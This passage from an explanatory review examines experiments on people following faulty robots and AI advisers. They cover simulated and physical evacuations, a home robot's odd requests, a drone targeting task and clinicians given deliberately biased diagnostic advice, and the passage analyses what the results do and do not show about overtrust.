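The researchers' choice of which participants to exclude may also have exaggerated the effect of the late messages. They excluded anyone who could not remember the robot's message, which removed 29% of the 450 otherwise usable participants. The groups that saw no speech bubble ended up with 56 and 58 people, and the others with between 25 and 41, so the exclusions evidently fell on the speech-bubble groups. People who remembered a message that appeared over the robot during the emergency must have been looking at the robot, and they may have been more likely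 to follow it regardless of what the message said.

The effect of the message about the closer exit should concern designers. The two exits were about equally far away, but participants did not check. One unsupported sentence made people follow a robot that most of them would otherwise have abandoned, although it contained no information about whether the robot had become more reliable.

### Crowds and explanations

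Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, tested 480 people in a similar virtual office. Half had followed the robot on a figure-of-eight detour on the way to a meeting room. In the emergency, half the participants saw a crowd of animated people running towards a different exit. The researchers also compared one robot that led people to the exit with several robots that stood at junctions and pointed the way. Each of the eight groups had about 60 people, and the table gives the share of each group that followed the robots.

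| Situation in the emergency | No earlier error | Earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Robot leads, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Robots point, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robots point, crowd runs the other way | 2% | 3% |

Without a crowd, 75% of people followed a robot that led them if it had made no mistake, and 60% did if it had, a drop small enough to be chance in groups of this size. With a crowd, the same mistake reduced following from 45% to 12%, a drop far too large to be chance. This suggests that an earlier error matters more when people can see somebody else to follow, but the experiment was too small to establish that the two drops really differ.

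Following a crowd can be sensible when a guide seems unreliable, because other people may know where the exit is. Nayyar and Wagner point out that the crowd gave participants information that the other groups lacked. So the result does not show whether people were conforming or weighing the evidence.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, took the situation in which only 12% had followed the robot and about 78% had run with the crowd. They kept the detour and the crowd but had the robot display a message. The 240 new participants each saw one of four versions:

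- When the robot only asked whether they would like to follow it, 22% did.
- When it added "because I am a robot", 25% followed.
- When it described itself as an emergency robot, 32% followed.
- When it claimed to know the closest exit, 44% followed.

Only the last two results were significantly higher than the 12% who had followed without any message. Psychologists call "Because I am a robot" a placebic explanation because it has the form of a reason but contains no relevant information. Earlier research found that such explanations can make people comply with requests. The robot's explanation may have had a small effect, but the experiment can't confirm it.

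When the robot claimed to know the closest exit, 44% of people followed it, almost the same as the 45% who followed a robot that had made no mistake. That one sentence apparently cancelled the effect of the error, though it again gave people no good reason to follow the robot, since both exits were equally far away. In a further experiment with 120 people, a much longer explanation persuaded no more of them than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

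Nayyar and colleagues took their no-message group from the earlier crowd experiment. Both experiments used the same virtual office and procedure, but people were not randomly assigned to see a message or not, which weakens that comparison. The comparison between the four messages does not have this problem, and it showed that the claim about the closest exit worked significantly better than the bare request.

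### Virtual reality and recent work

Wagner turned to virtual reality to make emergencies feel more threatening. He and Colin Holbrook of the University of California, Merced, also wanted to ensure that participants would not follow a robot only because they assumed the simulation required it. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a simulation in which participants wear a headset, sit on a swivel chair and walk by sliding their feet. They first meet a physical robot in the laboratory, which then accompanies them into a virtual copy of the same room.

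The robot takes participants on a tour of a university building and reminds them that they can go wherever they like. At the end, they choose an exit and lead the way out. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. Participants then hear gunfire and see a person shot and a window shatter. The robot advises them to hide, although there are exits nearby, and later tries to lead them towards a distant exit near the gunman, away from the exits others have escaped through. Wagner also describes a version with a rapidly spreading fire.

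Unlike the corridor experiment, this one has a comparison group that shows what people do without the robot's advice. In that group, the robot announces that it is powering down. However, every group sees the robot make navigation errors, so the experiment can measure how often people follow a robot that has made errors, but not how much the errors make people less likely to follow it.

Holbrook and colleagues say that participants took the shooting seriously and behaved much as people had in studies of physical robots. They give no figures, so readers can't tell whether nearly everyone followed, as in the corridor, or only more people than in the mazes. They were also adding a suit that uses electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries painful, which would give participants a real reason to avoid bad advice.

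More recent work has not settled the question. Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, argue that legal liability and problems of trust largely prevent robots from guiding people in emergencies. They instead asked 56 people to escape from a virtual hotel while four robots moved out of the way using different strategies. Participants preferred robots that pulled aside, but the experiment did not include a guide.

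*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) compared real and virtual settings directly, though not in an evacuation. Its 28 participants worked with robots to guard computer servers, half of them in real buildings and half in a virtual copy. Workload differed significantly between the groups, and interviews suggested that the type of trust people had in the robots also differed. The sample is small, but this kind of comparison is needed to find out why the results from the corridor and the simulations differ.

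### Why the screen and the building might differ

The settings differed in several ways at once. The table compares the corridor with the survival maze and the virtual office where 24% of participants followed after a detour.

| Factor | Survival maze | Virtual office | Smoke-filled corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | People had to accept or decline the robot | Instructions said that any path was allowed | Exit signs, which many people missed |
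| Cost of the first failure | Usually a simulated death | A longer walk | A longer walk |
| The two tasks | Escape twice | Go to a meeting room, then escape | Go to a meeting room, then escape |
| Robot | On a screen | On a screen | Physically present |
| Signs of danger | Text and a countdown | Text and a countdown | Smoke and an alarm |
| Other people | None | None | Experimenters nearby |

The virtual office experiment makes two of these differences unlikely explanations. The robot's first failure there caused no serious loss, yet most people stopped following it, so the harmlessness of the detour can't by itself explain the corridor result. People in the virtual office also went from an ordinary task to an emergency, as people in the corridor did, and most behaved as if the robot's failure in the first was relevant to the second. This weakens the objection that participants in the corridor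 saw no connection between getting lost on the way to a meeting and finding an exit.

It is less clear how much reminding people that they have a choice affects whether they stop following. In the virtual office, people left a robot without first having to accept or decline its guidance. But the instructions told them that they could take any path, and they had just answered a question about how well the robot had guided them. Both could have prompted people to use what they knew. No experiment has compared people who received such prompts with people who did not. The virtual-reality simulation emphasises freedom of choice even more, so its results could be informative if the researchers publish figures.

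Smoke and noise are another difference whose effect has not been tested. Georgia Tech Research Institute contrasted the corridor with earlier simulations that lacked a realistic emergency, which suggests that a sense of danger made people follow. But participants in the corridor gave the emergency low scores for realism, and people in the mazes were less willing to use the robot when survival was at stake than when money was. Real fear might still affect people differently from a countdown on a screen, since it could narrow their attention to the brightest object in view.

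Other people affected participants' behaviour in the crowd experiment, but this can't explain why results differed between the corridor and the virtual office, because neither had a crowd. Participants in the corridor may have wanted to cooperate with the experimenters nearby, which someone at home on Mechanical Turk has less reason to do. Nobody has tested this explanation in an evacuation. Nayyar and Wagner planned physical experiments in which actors would ignore the robot's directions, which would at least show whether the crowd effect also occurs in a building.

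The robot's physical presence is the difference with the most indirect evidence, and that evidence is mixed. Dallas and colleagues review one study that found no significant difference in trust between virtual and physical robots. In another, people at first behaved less trustingly towards the virtual robot, but the difference disappeared as they got used to it. An evacuation lasts only a minute or two, so people would have little time to get used to a virtual robot.

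People were also more likely to follow a robot that had made no mistake in a real building than in a simulation. In simulations without a crowd, between 70% and 85% of people used or followed a robot that led the way and had not yet failed. In the corridor, all 13 people in the direct-route group followed the robot, and in the later physical evacuation from Wagner's laboratory, about 95% of people did. That evacuation included the system of robots that stand and point, which only 27% of people had followed in simulation when there was no crowd and no earlier error. Part of the difference between simulated and physical evacuations therefore isn't explained by how people respond to errors.

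The available alternatives may explain more than any of these factors. In the virtual office, signs pointed to a second exit nearby, and 126 of the 149 people who did not follow the robot took it, while 11 went back to the entrance. In the corridor, the marked exit was the entrance, the way to it was full of smoke, and many people had not seen the sign. After a detour, 12% of people followed the robot when a crowd was running to another exit, 24% when there was only a sign, and 60% when there was no crowd and neither exit was in view. The corridor, where everyone followed, extends this pattern. These percentages come from different experiments, so other differences could explain the pattern, but it suggests that people act on what they know about a faulty robot mainly when they can see an alternative.

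Testing this would require running the same evacuation in a building and in a virtual copy of it, varying whether there was an earlier error and whether a second exit was in plain view. In 2022, Wagner announced plans to compare virtual and physical evacuations, but no results appear to have been published. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know which setting better reflects how people would behave in a real emergency.

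## Faulty robots in everyday tasks

Evacuees have seconds to choose and may not see a second exit, but a guest asked by a host's robot to pour juice into a plant has time to think and can refuse. If guests still obey a robot they consider faulty, smoke and missed exit signs can't fully explain why people follow faulty robots.

### Orange juice in a plant pot

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a robot's mistakes make people trust it less, with 40 participants in the University of Hertfordshire's robot research house. Each participant arrived alone, supposedly to have lunch with a friend, and found only the friend's robot at home. The robot worked properly for some participants. For the others it made mistakes, such as carrying out a selection incorrectly and sometimes driving the wrong way.

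In both conditions, the robot then asked the participant to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop. Finally, it gave the participant the password for the friend's account.

People who had met the faulty robot rated it as significantly less reliable and trustworthy, but the researchers found no substantial difference in how often the two groups complied. Compliance did depend on the kind of task, for example on whether its effects could be undone.

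A University of Hertfordshire press release, *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, reports that 89.4% of participants followed the robot's instructions. This is probably the share of all responses to the four requests, since 143 out of 160 gives that percentage and no whole number out of 40 does. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, by Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, reports that 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice. If both figures are right, 13 of the 17 refusals concerned the juice, and the other four concerned the letters, the laptop or the password.

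Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, claim that no participant in Salem and colleagues' study carried out the tasks that breached digital privacy. That can't be right if the 89.4% is a share of all responses, because compliance could not have exceeded 75% without the password task. Salem and colleagues themselves mention breaches of privacy.

About a third of participants refused to pour juice into a plant, whether or not their robot had made mistakes earlier. They seem to have paid more attention to the harm the task would do than to how well the robot worked. The request itself was also a sign that the robot had probably malfunctioned. Both groups received this request, so comparing them shows only the added effect of the earlier mistakes.

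As in the smoke-filled corridor, this comparison could have missed a moderate effect of the robot's earlier error. If there were 20 people in each group, ten of the 13 juice refusals would have had to come from the faulty robot's group for Fisher's exact test to show a significant difference. The other requests produced so few refusals that they could hardly have shown one.

The participants' own explanations appear in a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015). The researchers sorted the answers into three categories, which could overlap:

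- 26 of the 40 participants said that they were just taking orders or following instructions, which the researchers call "autopilot mode".
- Eight referred to the experiment or said that they would not normally behave like this.
- Six expressed regret.

One person whose answer was categorized as "autopilot" "thought it was odd but did not question the decision", which suggests that not everyone in that category was acting without thinking. Eight people mentioned the experiment, which is probably an undercount because the researchers did not ask about it directly. In interviews, some participants said they would have done anything the robot asked because the experience was so new to them, and some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. A few brought up Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority. Washburn and colleagues write that nobody cited the robot's authority, which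 is hard to reconcile with those comments.

Trust is a poor explanation for the compliance, because the groups complied equally despite differing in trust. Novelty and a wish to be a good participant fit the comments better. Participants also had nothing of their own to lose, because the letters, the plant and the private account belonged to a fictional friend. One reviewer pointed out this weakness to Salem and colleagues.

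### Odd requests from robots that had not failed

People also carry out strange requests from robots that have given no sign of a fault. In an earlier experiment, participants moved books for a humanoid robot that was either in the room or shown on live video. They readily cooperated with ordinary tasks in both cases, but were more likely to throw books away at the robot's request if it was in the room.

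Politeness explains the difference somewhat better than a belief in the robot's ability, because participants had no reason to think that the robot was less competent on video. They also kept a greater distance from the robot when it was physically present, much as they might with a person. This is behavioural evidence for one possible reason why people in the corridor followed more readily than people at a screen, although the experiment involved no error and participants risked nothing by complying.

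Booth and colleagues removed a different influence by not telling students until afterwards that they were in an experiment. In March 2016 they placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where a hidden operator made it ask passers-by to let it in or out. In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies and the branding of an invented delivery company, and said it was making a delivery. The table shows how many individuals and groups helped it.

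| Robot and request | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Robot with cookies asks to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The students knew of no fault in the robot, but signs at the doors discouraged letting in strangers, and less than a week before the study an email had warned students about thieves who got in this way. Most people who were alone when they met the plain robot left it outside. This may not have been caution, because several said they did not know what the robot was for and saw no harm in leaving it there. Booth and colleagues had expected people to be more willing to let the robot out than in. The result went in that direction, but with 26 individuals the difference could easily be chance. The data are also too limited to support their claim that people were equally likely to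 do either.

People on their own were more willing to let the robot in when it had cookies, apparently because the cookies gave it a believable reason to be there. Politeness was probably not their main reason for helping, since it should have led them to hold the door for the plain robot too. Accepting the robot's reason for being there is closer to trust than politeness is, but it is trust in the robot's purpose rather than in how well it works. Groups let the robot in without such a reason. Curiosity probably mattered more for them, since they often laughed and talked about how cool the robot was, and one person admitted letting it in only to share the video on Snapchat.

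### Thirteen of fifteen

In the best-known result from the dormitories, someone mentioned in 15 of the 72 trials that the robot might be a bomb, and people helped it anyway in 13 of those 15. They did so in seven of the eight trials with individuals and six of the seven with groups. The 15 trials came from all the conditions, so some may have involved a robot that was asking to leave.

People who mentioned a bomb helped more often than everyone else (87% against 51%). This difference was not quite statistically significant, and the way Booth and colleagues collected the answers may have produced it. They combined fears that people voiced at the door with fears that came up in the interview afterwards, when a question about concerns could have suggested the idea. According to one description of the interview, the researchers asked people who had helped about their concerns, but asked people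 who had refused only why they refused. According to another, they asked everyone both questions. In 18 trials, people declined to be interviewed. A student who feared a bomb, hurried past and declined the interview would have been counted as having no such fear.

This does not fully explain the 13 trials. These students had almost nothing to lose by refusing, so under the rule from the first section, even a small chance of a bomb was enough reason to keep the robot out, provided they thought of it before they opened the door. They may have considered a bomb unlikely, or assumed the dormitory's security guard would deal with it. Booth and colleagues suggest the second explanation, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, but no participant gave it as a reason.

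Booth and colleagues call these cases overtrust, which they define as a belief that the robot will neither deceive people nor put them at risk. But they also count every robot that gets into a secure area as a case of overtrust, even when the student who lets it in thinks it might be a bomb and so doesn't hold that belief.

There is also no evidence that people are more careless with robots than with other people. Booth and colleagues cite a report from around 1999 in which undercover agents tried 75 times to get into restricted areas of airports by following employees, and succeeded 71 times.

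### A delivery robot in a library

In April and May 2022, Washburn and colleagues asked students in a university library to follow a robot to three stops and deliver a package at each. The robot's purpose was clear, but its individual requests were not. The second stop was outside a common room that might have been off limits. Nine of 11 people who were alone left an unlabelled package on the floor outside, while five of seven took a labelled one into the room. The labelled trials began a week later and followed a different route, so the label may not explain the whole difference, but the result resembles the effect of the cookies.

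The last stop on the first route was an emergency exit, and nobody opened it for the robot. The researchers interpret this as a limit to overtrust, but the robot had only stopped and beeped, and participants were unsure what they were supposed to do, so leaving the door closed doesn't show that they refused a request. One of them left the package on the ground and explained that an Amazon driver "wouldn't open someone's door".

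The robot also nudged the emergency exit in front of three people, and all three concluded that it was malfunctioning. One ran back to the start to report it. Washburn and colleagues infer that a fault changes behaviour when its bad consequences are obvious enough. Three people are too few to establish that, and the robot had still not made a request they could accept or decline. The episode does suggest that people recognise a fault more readily when it occurs in the action they are asked to support than when it happened earlier in another task.

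### Four weeks with a pet feeder

Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 participants to imagine going on holiday and leaving a robot to feed their cat. Participants first watched the robot prepare food either correctly or badly, and read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. During the imagined holiday, the feeder worked for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. The robot made no requests, so politeness towards it can't explain how often people gave up an excursion to check on the cat.

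| | Before the holiday | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Participants knew that the cat could survive for two and a half days without food, and that they had to call for help after the second missed feeding, so checking every other day, or three to four times a week, would always have been enough. On average, participants checked about that often in the first week but much less often by the third. Of the 110 imaginary cats, 64 died.

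Participants had less reason to relax than three perfect weeks might suggest, because they saw the feeding results only on days when they checked. By the end of the third week, the average participant had seen about eight successful feedings. Someone who started with no opinion (a Beta(1,1) prior) would then expect the feeder to work 90% of the time. But a feeder that breaks usually stays broken, so one failure makes the next much more likely. If failures were independent, the chance of missed feedings on both days of any given pair would be only 1%, and fewer checks might be worth the risk.

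The demonstration strongly affected people's initial trust. Those who had watched the robot prepare food badly rated their trust at 3.5 before the holiday, compared with 6.5 for those who had seen it succeed. After a week of use, the ratings were 6.8 and 7.6. Some of this convergence is reasonable. A person with no prior opinion who counts the demonstration as one trial would expect a success rate of 33% after a bad demonstration and 67% after a good one. After three successful checks, these expectations would rise to 67% and 83%.

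The demonstration produced a three-point gap in initial trust but had no significant effect on how often people checked or whether the cat died. Salem and colleagues found the same pattern, although this study had no robot in the room and no request to obey. The demonstration may still have had an effect. The cat died for 52% of people who saw the bad demonstration and 64% of those who saw the good one. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 6 points in the opposite direction to 30 points in this one. The analysis of checks also covered the whole holiday, so it could have missed a difference that lasted only a few days.

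Customer reviews mattered even less. Good reviews raised initial trust from 4.7 to 5.3, but the difference disappeared once people had used the robot. After the failures, people who had read good reviews trusted it less than those who had read bad ones (3.0 against 3.9), perhaps because they felt misled. The reviews had no significant effect on checking or on the cat's survival.

When the feeder began to fail, trust fell by more than half, but checks rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 a week. These weekly totals can't show how people behaved once they knew about the failures. Participants chose some of that week's excursions before anything had gone wrong, and those who chose an excursion on a day when the feeder failed did not see the failure. Participants rated their trust at the end of the week, after learning what had happened.

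Trust built on experience explains the decline in checking better than curiosity or politeness, since checks fell as trust rose, but the appeal of the excursions also contributed. Participants who skipped a check saw jungle pictures and interesting facts instead of a tedious video of a car journey. This gave them a small but real reward for skipping, while the cat they put at risk was imaginary. Most said they would have behaved the same way in reality. Pet owners lost somewhat fewer cats than other participants (51% against 63%), but this difference was also not significant. People might well have checked more often with a real animal at home, whichever demonstration they had seen.

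## Advice from fallible AI on killing and on diagnosis

The cat owners had to decide how closely to watch a machine that did a job for them. People with an AI adviser still do the job themselves, and they can form an opinion before hearing the advice, then keep it or give it up. Researchers can therefore measure how often people are right before they hear the advice, which they could only guess at in the evacuation studies. They can also raise the stakes from a pet to human lives, at least in imagined scenarios.

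### A robot that admits it can be wrong

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put participants in charge of a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants answered again. Finally, they either fired a missile or withdrew.

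The researchers showed participants images of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice. The robot told participants that it was programmed to process this kind of image, that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. In fact, it processed no images and disagreed with the participant's first answer in half of the rounds, regardless of which answer was correct.

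Participants received no feedback during the task. They had a general warning, but they never saw the robot make an error, unlike the people who watched the guide robot lose its way.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults online |
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
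| Decision about firing reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identification kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

In Experiment 1, accuracy fell by about 18 points in the rounds in which the robot disagreed with participants. When it agreed, they changed almost no answers, so accuracy over all 12 rounds fell by about nine points, to roughly 63%.

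The fall of almost 24 points in Experiment 2 is harder to accept. If people had switched regardless of whether they were right, about 45% of their final answers would have been correct. For the figure to be as low as 41.3%, they must have given up correct answers more readily than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite. Unless first answers were unusually accurate in the rounds with a disagreement, the real fall must have been smaller.

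The robot's appearance and physical presence made little difference. In Experiment 1, participants were about equally likely to follow the advice of a life-sized humanoid robot whether they sat opposite it or saw it projected on a screen. In Experiment 2, people reversed 67.9% of identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a talking machine with cameras did, and 65.1% when the same machine displayed its answer in a text box. The similar rate for the text box counts against politeness as the main reason for switching, since few people feel obliged to be polite to text on a screen. The results also don't support the idea that a robot's physical presence makes people follow it, although taking advice at a desk is quite different from walking behind a robot in a corridor.

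### When switching is a mistake

Whether these participants relied too much on the robot depends on how good an adviser they had reason to think it was. There were only two possible answers, so whenever the person and the robot disagreed, exactly one of them was right. As before, let q be the chance that the person is right alone and r the chance that the adviser is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that the person's first answer is the correct one after a disagreement is

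q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r].

For someone who is right 72% of the time, the result depends heavily on the adviser:

| How often the adviser is right | Chance that the person is right after a disagreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 |
| 72% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.22 |

Switching therefore improves accuracy only if the adviser is right more often than the person. Random advice is right half the time, so participants would have done best to ignore it. If the adviser had been right 90% of the time, they should have switched whenever it disagreed with them.

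Most participants seem to have believed that their adviser was the better kind. In Experiment 2, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. Switching was reasonable given those beliefs, but the beliefs were mistaken. People overestimated the robot, which is overtrust in the narrow sense, but they may also have underestimated themselves. Their average confidence in a first answer was only about 55 out of 100 in both experiments, although that scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely", so it does not translate directly into a probability.

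The warning gave participants little reason to think otherwise, because "fallible" applies both to an adviser that is right 90% of the time and to one that guesses. They had also heard that the robot was programmed for such images, and it had agreed with them in a practice round.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have worked out that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time, but this is weak evidence of a fault. A 90% accurate adviser would disagree with a 72% accurate person in about four rounds out of 12, compared with six for an adviser that guesses. Six disagreements are only about twice as likely with the guessing adviser as with the accurate one. People who doubted their own memory could also have put the disagreements down to their own guessing, since someone who guesses will disagree half the time even with a perfect adviser.

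People could tell to some extent which of their first answers were weak. Those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had been more confident at first (66 out of 100 in Experiment 1) than those who switched (49). If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot disagreed, the totals for Experiment 1 imply that people gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The answers they gave up had still been correct about two-thirds of the time, which was more often than the robot's.

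Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to switch. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people switched at least partly because they trusted its competence, and not merely because they wanted to conform. But participants gave these ratings after the task. Someone who had followed the robot for 12 rounds might have decided that it must be intelligent, just as people in the smoke-filled corridor may have inferred their trust from what they had done. In Experiment 1, those who switched were no more confident in the new answer than in the old one, so the robot had hardly convinced them, and they may have thought the two answers were about equally likely to be right.

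People were more reluctant to switch towards killing than away from it. In both experiments, the odds that they would act against their first identification were a little over twice as high when they had first identified an enemy as when they had first identified civilians. This makes sense if they thought killing a civilian was worse than sparing an enemy, even though the instructions said that both mistakes would cost innocent lives.

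Every participant heard the robot say that it could be wrong, so the experiments can't show whether this warning reduced reliance. They also had no human adviser for comparison, and none of the samples consisted of people who make such decisions for a living. The researchers acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn and colleagues, 2026) addresses two of these gaps. In this survey experiment, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy and a demographically similar sample of the public from several countries identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then reconsider. The researchers call their findings limited but conclude that military education and exposure to AI can shape how AI influences matters of war and peace. If so, results from students and online volunteers may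 not apply to the officers who will use these systems.

### A visible fault in a diagnosis

Participants in the drone task could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. A clinician who receives a wrong suggestion usually still has the patient's history, test results and scans. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, contrasts laboratory analysers, which supply data for the clinician to interpret, with AI systems, which it describes as supplying interpretations. The clinician can, at least in principle, check those interpretations against the data.

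*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians would trust a faulty model less if they could see what it based its prediction on. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

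Participants assessed two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's prediction. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

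About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, an image that highlights the parts of the X-ray on which a prediction is based. For patients over 80, it could highlight low bone density, a sign of age but not of pneumonia. A clinician who could interpret this had evidence of an error while making the diagnosis. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the baseline of 73.0%.

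| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from biased predictions (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is slightly stronger than the interval supports. The heatmaps did not eliminate the harm, but they could have removed more than half of it or made it a little worse.

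Jabbour attributes the small effect to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A coloured patch over a bone shows where the model found something useful, but not why it was useful. A clinician has to recognise that bone density can stand in for age, and then that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. Someone who does not make both connections might think the model has found a real sign of disease that they missed. Many clinicians may therefore have seen the evidence of the model's fault without understanding it, so the experiment does not show that they knew the model was wrong and followed it anyway.

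The results also give a rough idea of how many biased predictions clinicians could tolerate before they would be better off without the model. Suppose a share *b* of predictions is biased and the rest are like the standard model's. Without heatmaps, the average gain is

2.9 × (1 − *b*) − 11.3 × *b*,

which is positive as long as *b* is below about 20%. With heatmaps, the limit rises to about 33%. Both figures rest on imprecise estimates, and a real hospital would have a different mix of patients. But they show that clinicians can benefit from a model even if it sometimes misleads them badly, so a loss on the biased cases alone does not prove that they relied on it too much.

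### Doctors who had studied AI's faults

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional reference sources.

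Of the doctors, 22 received unmodified recommendations, and the other 22 received a set in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six. This second group knew that a language model can be wrong, but had to find out for themselves which recommendations were wrong. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

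Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a score that gives points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against them, and for sensible next steps. Doctors with unmodified recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those whose recommendations contained errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

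These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores in those three, the difference in the other three was about twice as large, roughly 28 points on the main score. It would be even larger among the doctors who looked at the faulty recommendations.

Wrong advice clearly still affected these doctors after the course, but the trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no group of untrained doctors who received the same errors. The drone experiments also lacked a comparison group, since everybody in them heard the warning.

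The Pakistani trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference could come from the benefit of good advice instead of the harm of bad advice. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, standard predictions improved accuracy by about three percentage points and biased ones reduced it by about 11, so a direct comparison would have shown a difference of about 14. The Pakistani trial made only the direct comparison, so it shows that the quality of the advice greatly affected the diagnoses, but not how the doctors with faulty advice would have done alone.

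The result also doesn't prove that the doctors trusted ChatGPT too much. The system was wrong in half of the cases in this trial, probably far more often than the doctors had reason to expect. Whether they could reasonably have caught the errors depends on how much the information in each case contradicted the recommendation.

Other research suggests that clinicians catch some errors. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect AI advice separately. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, but two of the studies found that clinicians agreed with it less often than with correct advice. Experts and more self-confident people were also less likely to follow incorrect advice. Similarly, the students in the drone task gave up their wrong answers more readily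 than their correct ones. People in both settings were selective about which advice they followed, but not enough to keep their performance from falling.

Doubts about a system may not help much with this filtering. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study, physicians decided how many doses of an effective drug to give patients, some of whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. Most physicians gave more doses to the wrongly classified patients, whatever they thought of the system's reliability, and judged the drug to be more effective in those patients. The researchers had expected the classification to have more influence on physicians who considered the system reliable.

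This differs from the drone experiments, in which people who thought more highly of the robot followed it more. One possible reason is that the physicians received the classification with the patient and had no opinion of their own to overrule, so even those who doubted it had no other answer to choose. Treating one group more intensively may also have produced more recoveries that physicians could credit to the drug, making the wrong classification look right.

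### Errors that remain after the system has gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants imagined that they were diagnosing a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. They learned, for example, that a sample with more dark cells was positive and one with more light cells was negative. The supposed AI labelled most samples correctly, but it always mislabelled those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Anyone who had learned the rule could tell from the pictures that these labels were wrong.

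In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, people who saw the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten problem samples, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. The other two experiments recruited nearly 200 people each through an online platform and had a second phase, in which the researchers could switch the AI off or on. The table shows the share of problem samples each group got wrong.

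| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI continued to make its errors after it was removed. In the third experiment they made almost as many as before, with no statistically significant decrease. Participants who began without the AI got 93% of the problem samples right, but when its labels appeared, they made as many errors as people who had the labels from the start.

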